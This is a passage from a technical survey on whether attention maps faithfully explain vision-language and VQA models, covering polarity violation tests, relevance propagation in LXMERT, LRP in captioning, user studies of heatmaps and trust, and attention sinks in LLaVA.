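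Visual question answering also has two inputs, but these results may not carry over to the Up-Down model. In the pair models that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the second text affects the prediction only through the attention weights, so a model with uniform weights has no access to it. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, accuracy with uniform weights fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the level of random guessing. The large drops therefore partly measure the loss of the second text. The Up-Down model would keep the question under uniform weights, because it also feeds the question directly into its final layers.

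Later work has not settled the dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability (2024)* finds no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention (2026)* still describes the matter as contested. *ICE (2026)* tested attention in newer language models by removing the words it highlighted and either closing the gaps or filling them with retrieved text. A score of about 50% means the highlighted words mattered no more than random ones. On sentence pairs, attention in Llama-3.2 scored 86.4% with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement text, while attention in Qwen scored about 77% with either method. The choice of removal method can therefore greatly change how faithful attention appears.

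### From words to boxes

The Up-Down model has less of the mixing that weakened attention as an explanation in text models. No recurrent network processes the region features before the model weighs them, although each feature includes some of its box's surroundings. The closest match among the text models is probably Serrano and Smith's convolutional networks, in which each vector depends on a few neighbouring words. This suggests that attention over boxes should be more faithful than attention over LSTM vectors, but still imperfect.

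Overlap between boxes has the opposite effect, because weight can move between near-duplicates without changing the answer. The JSD would be large, although a heatmap would look almost the same. An adversarial test on boxes should therefore compare the heatmaps pixel by pixel as well as comparing the weights. The more serious case is a large box that contains the stovetop, the oven and the counter, because moving weight to it from the stovetop's box could change the heatmap a lot but the answer very little.

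The number of possible answers also limits the adversary. In the three-region example, the alternative weights kept the original answer's score at 1.40 but lowered the rival's from 1.17 to 0.50. Only the original weights keep both scores the same. For a film-review classifier, the adversary has to preserve only one probability, while the Up-Down model scores 3,129 answers. Keeping all those scores nearly fixed should be harder, although an adversary that only had to preserve the winning answer would have more freedom.

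In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) replaced a trained Up-Down model's attention weights over object proposals with random ones, and its accuracy on GQA questions fell by 7.39%. When they instead used weights based on the annotated relevant regions, accuracy rose by 8.00%. The weights therefore affect the answers, but the model kept most of its accuracy with random weights.

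However, random weights drawn from a uniform distribution are fairly even. With 36 boxes, few would exceed 0.06 after rescaling, so the test is closer to taking a plain average than to shuffling the weights so that the wrong box gets a large one. Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy over many questions, not the change in each answer, and they did not search for adversarial weights. Any claim about how far the weights over boxes could move without changing an answer is therefore still an inference from the text experiments.

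Chen and colleagues also compared the Up-Down model with MUTAN, another VQA model that used object proposals. On questions that both models answered correctly, the rank correlation between their attention weights was 0.61, and 0.46 when both used transformer attention. Two models can reach the right answer with noticeably different attention maps, much like the text classifiers with different random starting values.

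Serrano and Smith's result applies more easily to object-proposal attention than the adversarial search does, because it concerns the attention layer itself. In the Up-Down question-answering model, setting a box's weight to zero and rescaling the others is the same as deleting the box. Selvaraju and colleagues and Ying and colleagues report conflicting results, so it is unclear how well attention weights would rank the boxes in such a test. Reich and colleagues report that different methods rank the boxes very differently, even for the same model and questions.

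Transformers such as LXMERT again mix information across tokens, and they do so at every layer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* points out that the 2019 debate mostly concerned simple classifiers with one attention mechanism, while a transformer has many.

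## Testing whether highlighted regions support the answer

The softmax function never produces a negative weight, so an attention map cannot mark evidence as counting against an answer. Suppose a photograph shows a person with an open umbrella on a dry street, and a model answers "yes" to "Is it raining?" The umbrella probably raised the score for "yes" and the dry street probably lowered it. If the model gave both regions large weights, both are bright on the map, and a reader may take both as reasons for "yes." Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out effects would not reveal the error, because they measure the size of a change in the output but not its direction.

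In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Yibing Liu and colleagues tested whether explanations correctly show the direction of a feature's effect, meaning whether the feature supports or counts against the model's answer. They call this direction polarity, and argue that a faithful explanation must get both the polarity and the importance of each feature right.

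### The violation test

An explanation method gives every word or image region a score. The test takes the feature $x^*$ whose score $e^*$ is largest, ignoring the sign, and removes it from the input $x$. If $m$ is the probability of the model's original answer, the change is

$$\Delta C = m(x) - m(x \setminus x^*)$$

This is the comprehensiveness score for a single feature. It is positive if the model becomes less confident without the feature. The explanation violates polarity when the score and the change have opposite signs:

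$$e^* \cdot \Delta C < 0$$

Attention weights are always positive, so a violation occurs whenever removing the brightest region makes the model more confident. If the umbrella is brightest and removing it lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.62, the map passes. If the street is brightest and removing it raises the probability to 0.74, the map fails. A method with signed scores could pass in that case by giving the street a negative score.

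Yibing Liu and colleagues averaged results from three ways of removing a feature: deleting it from the list, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a blank (a vector of zeros for an image region). The choice of method can reverse the result for a region, as it did for region A in the earlier three-region example.

The test used nine datasets. Seven contain only text, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews or sorting news by topic, and the other two are VQA v2.0 and GQA. The text models had a recurrent or convolutional encoder and one attention layer. The four VQA models were Up-Down, a grid-feature model, and two transformers, LXMERT and VisualBERT. All but the grid-feature model received region features from a detector.

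### How often the brightest region lowers the answer

On VQA v2.0, raw attention weights violated polarity in 40% of cases overall, and in about 40% for the Up-Down model and LXMERT individually. Attention multiplied by its gradient, the main alternative, violated polarity in 6% of cases overall. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, did so in only 4% of cases on the Up-Down model.

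The table gives the average rates for nine datasets, including a comparison with random scores.

| Explanation method | Models with one attention layer | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

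In the transformers, the weights of the last attention layer were hardly better than random scores at picking a feature that supported the answer. Integrated gradients also lost most of their advantage in these models. Yibing Liu and colleagues suspected that depth was the cause, so they added non-linear layers to their text classifiers. Violations became more common for almost every method as they added layers.

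The test counts a change of 0.001 the same as a change of 0.4, so a violation rate near 50% does not mean that half of the brightest regions strongly oppose the answer. When several boxes cover the same object, removing one may barely change the output, and the direction of such a small change can be almost arbitrary. Some violations probably come from regions that hardly matter. These are still failures of the map, because it marks those regions as the most important.

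Common measures of faithfulness do not detect this problem. For LXMERT on GQA, sufficiency scores were nearly the same whether few or many of the explanations violated polarity. Yibing Liu and colleagues suggest that these measures involve so many features at once that an error in the highest-ranked one does not show. The features ranked just below it often had the right polarity.

### Multiplying attention by its gradient

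The gradient of an answer's score with respect to an attention weight measures how fast the score rises when that weight increases slightly and the others stay fixed. If $y$ is the score and $\alpha_i$ the weight of region $i$, the repaired explanation is

$$e_i = \alpha_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

Suppose the dry street has a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of −0.5 for the answer "yes", while the umbrella has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 2. Raw attention makes the street three times as bright as the umbrella. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives −0.30 for the street and 0.40 for the umbrella, so the umbrella becomes the main support for "yes" and the street counts against it. Raw attention produces the same map for every answer, but the gradients for "no" would be different, so the products give each answer its own map.

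Yibing Liu and colleagues also tested the sign and the size of the gradient separately.

| Explanation | VQA v2.0 | Yelp reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 40% | 31% | 28% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 27% | 16% | 18% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 25% | 15% | 7% |
| Attention × full gradient | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The size helps even though it leaves every score positive. It probably moves the highest score to a feature with a real effect, and such features tend to support the model's answer. But the size alone cannot distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it. In one Yelp review that a model classified as negative, raw attention gave positive scores to both "good service" and "horrible garbage."

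However, the gradient treats the weights as independent, but they must sum to one. As a result, region A in the three-region example gets a positive product even though removing it raises the answer's score.

### Following relevance through a transformer

The Up-Down question-answering model has only one set of attention weights to multiply, while LXMERT has many. LXMERT receives the question as word tokens and the image as 36 detected regions. Its self-attention layers pass information among words and among regions, and its cross-attention layers pass information between words and regions.

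Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, designed a method that keeps track of this mixing. For each layer, they combine the attention heads into one matrix. If $A_h$ contains the weights of head $h$, $H$ is the number of heads and $y$ is the score of the answer to be explained, then

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_h} \odot A_h\right)^{+}$$

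The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign replaces negative products with zero. Suppose two heads give a region weights of 0.5 and 0.8, with gradients of 0.4 and −0.3. The weights alone average 0.65. The products are 0.20 and −0.24. After the negative product is set to zero, the average is 0.10.

The method then goes through the layers in order and updates a table of relevance, $R$, which records how much of each original token has reached each current token. Before the first layer, every token contains only itself, so $R$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A self-attention layer changes it to

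$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Suppose that in one layer a frisbee's region passes information to a dog's region with a strength of 0.5, and in the next layer the dog's region passes information to the token that determines the answer with a strength of 0.4. The dog's relevance to the answer token is then 0.4, and the frisbee's is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The frisbee appears on the final map although the answer token never attended to it directly.

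For cross-attention, Chefer and colleagues keep separate tables for words, regions and the connections between them. If $t$ stands for text and $i$ for image, the table that connects words to regions changes to

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top} \bar{A}\, \bar{R}^{ii}$$

The matrix $\bar{A}$ connects the current word tokens to the current region tokens. The matrices on either side trace these tokens back to the original words and regions. The bars on them mark a normalisation that gives a token's own content the same total weight as everything it has received from others. Another update adds information that went from the text to the image and back again:

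$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A} R^{it}$$

The image table changes in the same way, with text and image swapped. After the last layer, the answer token's row of $R^{ti}$ contains one score for each of the 36 regions.

### Rollout and Grad-CAM

Attention rollout also combines layers, but without gradients. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) average the heads of each layer, mix the result equally with an identity matrix, and multiply the matrices of all layers. The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each token's own vector past the attention layer. In a small text model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, rollout had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out words, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. However, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial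 Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout does not depend on which class has the highest score. It would therefore highlight the same regions for "yes" and "no."

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), does depend on the answer. It was designed for convolutional networks, where it averages the gradient of the answer's score over each channel of the last feature map, sums the channels weighted by these averages, and sets negative results to zero. Chefer and colleagues adapted it to transformers by applying it to the heads of the last attention layer, so this version does not follow information through the earlier layers.

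### Deletion tests on LXMERT

Chefer and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 questions from the VQA validation set. They removed LXMERT's image regions step by step, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured accuracy at each step. They did the same for the words of the question. The table gives the area under each accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy during the removal. A good ranking produces a high number when the least relevant regions or words are removed first and a low number when the most relevant are removed first.

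| Method | Regions, least relevant first | Regions, most relevant first | Words, least relevant first | Words, most relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 60.08 | 59.21 | 37.99 | 34.14 |
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 |

A random ranking would give about the same number whether the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked items were removed first, so the gap between the two numbers indicates how informative a ranking is. For regions, the gap is 12.1 points with relevance propagation, 7.2 with raw attention, and only about one with rollout and Grad-CAM. For words, rollout does worse than a random ranking would, because removing its highest-ranked words did less damage than removing its lowest-ranked ones.

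Relevance propagation's advantage over raw attention is much smaller for regions than for words. One reason is that LXMERT can answer many questions without the image, which limits how far accuracy can fall. Accuracy remained well above zero even after every region was removed.

The object proposals may also make the task easier. When Chefer and colleagues left out the self-attention part of the cross-attention update, the results for regions were almost the same as before, at 62.18 and 50.57. They point out that LXMERT uses only 36 regions, and that non-maximum suppression has already removed many duplicates. The highest-ranked region was usually the same with or without this part of the update, and was often enough for the answer. Tracing how regions exchange information therefore contributed little. But adding up relevance from layer to layer was essential. When they kept only the newest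 contribution, the two results were nearly equal, at 60.41 and 60.40, so the ranking contained no useful information.

In the violation test on transformers, the region that relevance propagation ranked highest had the wrong polarity 21.2% of the time on average. This was less than half the rate for raw attention and the lowest of the ten methods compared, including random scores.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, criticise the way the method adds relevance from before and after an attention layer without asking which matters more. They replace the sum with a weighted one:

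$$R \leftarrow a R + (1-a)\,\bar{A}R$$

Here they scale each row of $\bar{A}$ to sum to one. $a$ depends on how strongly the token vectors before and after attention affect the output, which they estimate by multiplying the vectors by their gradients. They report better results in deletion tests on VQA and captioning. They chose a model with patch tokens for these tests because a detector would have done part of the selection before the explanation method began.

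### Signed relevance in captioning

Captioners are harder to test because a word can come from the image or from the words before it. In *Explain and Improve*, Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to two captioners with attention. One has an attention layer between two LSTMs, much like the Up-Down captioner.

Despite the similar name, LRP works differently from the method of Chefer and colleagues. It starts with the score of a word and distributes it backwards through every layer of the network. If a unit $z_j$ adds up inputs $y_i$ with weights $w_{ij}$ and has relevance $R_j$, input $i$ receives approximately

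$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \, \frac{y_i w_{ij}}{z_j}$$

If a score of 2 is the sum of 3 from one input and −1 from another, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −1. At the attention layer, Sun and colleagues treat the weights as fixed and distribute relevance over the image vectors. They don't trace how the model computed the weights, so a region that affected the caption only by shifting attention elsewhere receives no relevance for that effect. The method gives every pixel and every earlier word a signed score.

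Sun and colleagues covered the 20 most relevant patches of each image and checked whether the object word disappeared from the new caption. Across 9,645 object words, the word disappeared more often when LRP or Guided Grad-CAM, a more detailed variant of Grad-CAM, selected the patches than when attention did. The comparison probably favours detailed maps, because the attention map had only 14 by 14 cells. The test used grid features, so it does not show whether LRP would also rank proposed boxes better than attention.

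They also checked whether the sign of a score was meaningful. Positive LRP scores for a word such as "hydrant" tended to lie inside the object's annotated box, and negative scores tended to lie outside it. With Guided Grad-CAM, both positive and negative scores lay on the object, so a negative score did not indicate evidence against the word. Even for LRP, location is only indirect evidence that the signs are correct. A direct test would be to cover the areas with negative scores and check whether the word becomes more probable.

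The signs of the scores might also help detect objects that a captioner invents. If it writes "skateboard" mainly because of learned word patterns, the image should provide little support for the word. Sun and colleagues tried to separate 715 invented object words from 1,027 correct ones by how negative the lowest image scores were. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, LRP reached 0.602 and attention 0.560. A gate inside the captioner that balances image against text reached 0.601, about the same as LRP. Some invented words also had positive support from the image, as when the model mistook a yellow frisbee for a banana.

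Finally, they used LRP to fine-tune the captioners by strengthening the features that supported a word and weakening those that opposed it. With cross-entropy training and region features, the LSTM captioner's precision on common object words in Flickr30K was 65.0%, compared with 60.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its CIDEr score was slightly lower, at 52.2 compared with 53.3. On MS COCO, precision rose by less than a point. The comparison does not rule out that random changes to the features would have helped too, as random maps did for HINT.

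### Opposing and overlapping regions

Gradient weighting makes a map specific to an answer and makes the brightest region more likely to support that answer. However, the full relevance method of Chefer and colleagues discards negative products, so a region that opposes the answer looks the same as one that has no effect. A region that weakly opposes the answer can even appear to support it, because the method removes negative values before averaging. In the example with two heads, the products 0.20 and −0.24 sum to −0.04, but the region gets a positive score.

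Discarding negative scores remains common. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) describes them as generally considered unreliable and sets them to zero, which worked better than keeping them. However, the paper aimed to predict where people look, and people may well look at evidence against an answer.

Gradients also don't solve the problem of overlapping boxes. Suppose two boxes show the same stovetop, and the probability of "kitchen" is 0.9 with either box and 0.3 with neither. Removing one box doesn't change the probability, and the gradient may be close to zero for both. Ying and colleagues describe a measure that hides random sets of boxes and compares the average output when a given box is present with the average when it is hidden. If each box is hidden half the time, the average is 0.9 when a given stovetop box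 is present and 0.6 when it is hidden, so each box gets a score of 0.3. The sign of the score also shows whether a box raises or lowers the output, but the measure requires running the model many times for each question.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) instead divides the image into non-overlapping regions. It blocks attention to all the tokens of one region and treats the region as support for a word if the word becomes less probable. This avoids near-duplicate boxes, but two separate regions can still provide the same evidence. For example, a stovetop and a refrigerator can both indicate that a room is a kitchen.

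These rankings of regions do not establish how much an answer depends on the image as a whole. Chefer and colleagues tested regions and words separately, so the most relevant region could still matter less than an ordinary word in the question. However, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports that ranking image and text tokens together can give too little weight to the image.

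## Whether attention maps help people judge a model

People usually draw attention maps to help someone decide whether to believe a model's answer, but a deletion test can be run without anyone looking at the map. A person who sees a map may like it, trust the model more, or get better at predicting the model's answers or catching its errors. Some of these effects can occur without the others. For example, someone who accepts every answer because the maps look convincing likes the maps and trusts the model, but catches no errors.

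### Words linked to objects

In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2018) measured whether people found explanations convincing. Their system answers a question, writes a sentence to justify the answer, and colours the objects the sentence mentions. For a photograph of a surfer, it answered "surfing" and wrote "Because the man is riding a wave on a surfboard," with matching colours for words and objects.

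The system answers questions with a modified Up-Down model, which assigns attention weights to up to 80 segmented objects. The segments follow the objects' shapes, so the coloured areas include less background than boxes would. A second network, built like the Up-Down captioner, then writes the explanation from the question, the answer and the features that the first network weighted. For each word, it computes new attention weights over the objects and a number for how much the word should depend on the image. The system links a noun to the object with the largest weight if this number exceeds 0.5 and that weight exceeds 0.2. On average, it links 1.6 words per explanation.

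The explanation generator learned from human explanations, but people may give reasons that the model did not use. Wu and Mooney used Grad-CAM to estimate how much each object mattered for the predicted answer and for each human explanation, then compared the two sets of importance scores by cosine similarity. If the scores for the answer are 0.8 for the surfer and 0.2 for the wave, an explanation that depends only on the wave has a similarity of 0.24. Wu and Mooney discarded explanations below a threshold of 0.3, along with those for questions the model got wrong, which left about 15,000 of 29,000. They also trained the generator to increase the similarity. Similarity averaged 0.56 for newly generated explanations, compared with 0.38 after training on a random 15,000. Part of this gain is expected because the training optimized this score, but a separate check with LIME also showed an improvement.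 However, an answer and an explanation can depend on the same surfer for different reasons, so neither check establishes that the explanation gives the model's actual reason.

Crowd workers then rated 1,000 of the explanations. About 70% of the ratings were positive, both for how well the highlighted regions supported the answer and for how well they matched the coloured words. But all 1,000 explanations were for correct answers, so the ratings cannot show whether such explanations would also make wrong answers look right.

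### Justified trust

Akula and Zhu measured trust by how well people could tell when a model would be right and when it would be wrong. Justified positive trust is the share of the model's correct predictions that a person expects to be correct. Justified negative trust is the share of its wrong predictions that the person expects to be wrong. If a model is right on 80 of 100 images, someone who expects it to be right on all of them scores 100% for positive trust and 0% for negative trust. Someone who correctly expects 70 of the 80 successes and 10 of the 20 failures scores 87.5% and 50%. Akula and Zhu's measure of reliance is proportional to the sum of the two scores, so the second person scores higher than the one who trusts every prediction.

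The study used a bird classifier because earlier work had reported that attention agrees with feature importance on this task, so unfaithful maps could not be blamed for a poor result. It randomly assigned 180 people without a background in computer vision to nine groups. Every group first saw images with the model's predictions, and eight also saw one kind of explanation each. Five of these eight saw heatmaps, from Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP and two similar methods. The other three saw explanations based on concepts such as stripes, on features whose presence or absence mattered, or on changes to the image that would lead to a different prediction.

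The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations in justified trust or reliance. The groups that saw concepts or changes to the image did significantly better than the heatmap groups. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the heatmaps 1.5 to 2.1 for usefulness and the other explanations 6.1 to 7.4. In a further test, the heatmaps did not help people tell which of three classifiers were more reliable.

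The title "Attention cannot be an Explanation" is stronger than this experiment can support. The classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layer, and none of the five heatmap methods displays attention weights. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. The experiment does suggest that a heatmap can fail to help people even when it highlights features the model uses.

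In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people whether they believed individual predictions. They ran 19 studies of four explanation methods, with 950 participants in total. In one study, people saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the model's prediction, but not the name of the species. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so the maps did little to help them tell the two apart. The result does not show that the maps raised trust, because the study had no group without maps. People in such a group would have had nothing to judge by.

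In another study, people saw maps for four possible species and had to choose the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. People across all the studies still valued explanations. They said they would prefer a model without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, with the larger margin for high-risk uses.

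### Predicting a VQA model's answers and failures

If an attention map shows how a model works, people who see it should be better at predicting what the model will do. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* with 280 crowd workers and a VQA model that used grid features. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Each worker judged 100 images paired with the same question, such as "What room is this?" The first 50 images were for training and the last 50 for testing.

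Without feedback, workers correctly predicted whether the model would succeed or fail 62.66% of the time, slightly better than the 58.29% they would have scored by always predicting success. When workers learned after each training image whether the model had been right, their accuracy on the test images was 13 percentage points higher. Feedback also raised their accuracy at predicting the model's exact answer from 21.27% to 51.11%. For example, they learned that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed.

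Whether or not workers also received feedback, attention maps produced no statistically significant improvement, and neither did Grad-CAM maps or a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers. The Grad-CAM maps may still have contained useful information, because a small network given the question and the map predicted failures with 73.14% accuracy. A similar network given the question and general image features reached 65%. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they noticed that it was easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

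Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, had more success. They split 90 people into six equal groups. One group saw no explanations, and the other five each saw a different kind: spatial attention maps, object attention maps, an editable map, descriptions and labelled boxes, or all of these together. People predicted whether the model would answer correctly and then saw its answers. Those with explanations predicted more accurately, but the improvement was statistically significant only for questions that the model got wrong.

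It is unclear how much of this gain came from insight into the model. The boxes and descriptions used human annotations from Visual Genome. The object maps came from a version of the model with an object detector, but the answers came from a separate version that used grid features. These maps could help people judge how hard a question was without showing how the model would answer it.

People with the editable map could redraw the attention, and the program then multiplied the image features by their drawing and answered again. Unlike looking at a map, redrawing it intervenes on the model. These users were more confident in their predictions than the other groups, but on average less accurate. The group that saw every kind of explanation did no better than the others, and some of its members found the explanations overwhelming or contradictory.

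In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) tested whether people learned a model's general strengths. Participants ranked how well it handled questions about actions, attributes, objects and counting. By the end, the correlation between their rankings and the model's actual performance was 0.81 with maps and 0.76 without them for a grid model. For a transformer that also received object features, it was 0.92 with maps and 0.61 without. These results are encouraging, but each group had only ten people. The larger gain cannot be attributed to the object features, because the two models also computed attention differently. A user who knows that a model counts badly also cannot tell from that which of its counts are wrong.

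### Sensible maps for wrong answers

A plausible but unfaithful map, such as one that highlights the hydrant when the model answers "red" for every hydrant, may lead users to assume the model checked the colour. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) found that people reason roughly this way. Participants saw an image, a question and an attention map, and predicted whether a VQA model would answer correctly. They expected success more often when the map resembled the human attention maps in VQA-HAT. But this resemblance was a poor guide, because the average rank correlation between the model's maps and the human maps was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong.

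Ray and colleagues also created error maps. They trained a second network to predict when the VQA model would fail and used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions behind that prediction. The table gives the share of people's predictions that were correct with each type of map.

| Maps shown | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
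| Selected attention head and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Map trained to look human, with error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

On average, the ordinary maps did not make people more likely to trust the model when it was wrong. Sensible maps may have raised their expectations while odd ones lowered them, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The error maps helped people anticipate failures, but with the selected attention head, people also became more suspicious of the model when it was right.

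The map trained to look human resembled human attention much more closely, at 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones. The training therefore made the map look more sensible even when the model was wrong. Ray and colleagues also acknowledge that a map can be useful without being faithful. They designed a fake map that was bright in the centre when the second network predicted success and random otherwise. It scored far higher than any real map on their automatic measure of helpfulness, although it showed nothing about how the VQA model used the image.

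A study with clinicians comes closer to showing that a sensible map can lead people to accept a wrong answer. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge chest X-rays with advice from a VLM that was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists rated how clinically correct the explanations were.

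Overall, no type of explanation significantly changed the participants' accuracy. But more clinically correct maps improved accuracy when the advice was right and reduced it when the advice was wrong. Mismatches between map quality and advice (a good map with wrong advice, or a poor map with right advice) lowered accuracy by 4.9% compared with no explanation. A map can highlight the right part of a lung even when the model misreads it, so a misleading map may still be faithful. Kayser and colleagues did not test faithfulness, and none of these studies shows that an attention map known to be unfaithful increased trust in a wrong answer.

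Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They ranked written explanations first and maps last, slightly below no explanation. They also thought the model with maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two models' advice was equally accurate. Yet when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2% less accurate with written explanations than with maps.

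### Written explanations and newer models

The evidence is clearer that unfaithful written explanations can improve people's opinion of a model. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave VQA models greyscale versions of colour pictures, while the 160 participants saw the originals. One model wrongly answered that the season was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry," although it had received no colour information. Half the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. On real photographs about which this model answered wrongly, explanations raised its average rating out of 5 from 1.73 to 2.36 for recognising colours and from 1.64 to 1.96 for overall competence.

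User studies of newer VLMs have also looked at written explanations. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), people judged answers from models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL without seeing the image, as a blind user might have to. Some also saw a score that combined two automatic checks, one using another model to verify the explanation's visual details and one measuring how well the explanation ruled out other answers. On one dataset, adding the score to the explanation raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Changing the score's label made almost no difference, and scores that better matched the model's accuracy tended to help people more.

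*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study in which 200 people used heatmaps to guess which object a model was focusing on and rated their confidence. The study measures whether people can read a heatmap, but not whether it helps them catch a wrong answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) advises against using attention maps as trust signals because their sharpness gave no useful information about whether answers were correct.

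## Attention and correct answers in current vision-language models

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* advises against using attention maps as trust signals, based on tests of three VLMs that divide the image into patches. Unlike the Up-Down question-answering model, such VLMs have no single obvious attention map to examine. Whether their attention contains information about correctness depends partly on which of their many attention weights a researcher examines.

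### From patches to words

In a VLM such as LLaVA-1.5, a visual encoder produces the patch vectors, and a small network called the projector converts them into the form the language model uses for words. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, describe the usual order of the tokens as general instructions, the image, the user's question, and then whatever the model has written so far. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

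In this design the patches come before the question, so their vectors inside the language model are the same whatever the user asks. The question can affect which patches are selected only when later tokens attend back to them. Patch processing is therefore bottom-up, while attention from the question and answer is top-down.

LLaVA-1.5-7B produces 1,024 attention maps for a single answer word, so a researcher has to choose one or average some of them. Text tokens also receive part of the attention. Once the software rescales the image's share, the map has a brightest patch even if the head gives 95% of its weight to text tokens.

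Attention to the image also varies by layer. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B receive less attention per token than text tokens in every layer, but that the gap narrows in deeper layers. The first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the image patches. Layers 6 to 11 give the image little attention, with no clear pattern, while layers 16 to 26 concentrate on a few places in the image.

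### Attention sinks

Some patches are bright on many attention maps. In one photograph, Kang and colleagues found the same irrelevant patches highlighted for the words "knife" and "cup." Because these patches stayed bright when the word changed, the team looked for a cause in the patches' own vectors.

These vectors have enormous values at a few fixed positions. Let $x$ be a token's vector of $n$ numbers and $D$ the set of these positions. The measure compares the largest value at these positions with the typical size of the numbers in the vector:

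$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k^2}}$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, $D$ contains only two of the 4,096 positions, 1415 and 2533. If the typical size is 1 and the value at position 2533 is −35, the score is 35. Kang and colleagues call a patch a visual sink if its score is at least 20. Most visual sinks lie in the background. The token that marks the beginning of a text is a well-known attention sink in language models, and its extreme values are also at positions 1415 and 2533, so the VLM appears to inherit the mechanism from its language model.

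Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks. This barely changed the model's performance, but blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it substantially. The sinks also added less to the text tokens' vectors than other patches did, despite their large weights. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* described the same effect in text models, where a large weight multiplies a very short vector. The brightest patch on a VLM's attention map may therefore be one of the least important.

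The weight on a sink may still have a purpose. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the weight on sinks, including those in the text, to the other image patches. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the object-presence benchmark POPE rose from 84.76% to 85.87% when they did this only in heads that attended mainly to image content, but the model scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried when they did it in every head. A likely reason is that a head's weights must sum to one, so when a head has nothing useful to pass on, its weight must go somewhere harmless. Blocking a sink removes very little information, while moving its weight elsewhere adds information that later layers may not be able to handle.

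### Heads that locate objects

Averaging attention over all heads mixes these sinks with everything else, and the result usually looks like scattered noise. A few heads are much more informative. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found heads, which they call localisation heads, that reliably highlight the object a phrase describes, such as "third banana from right."

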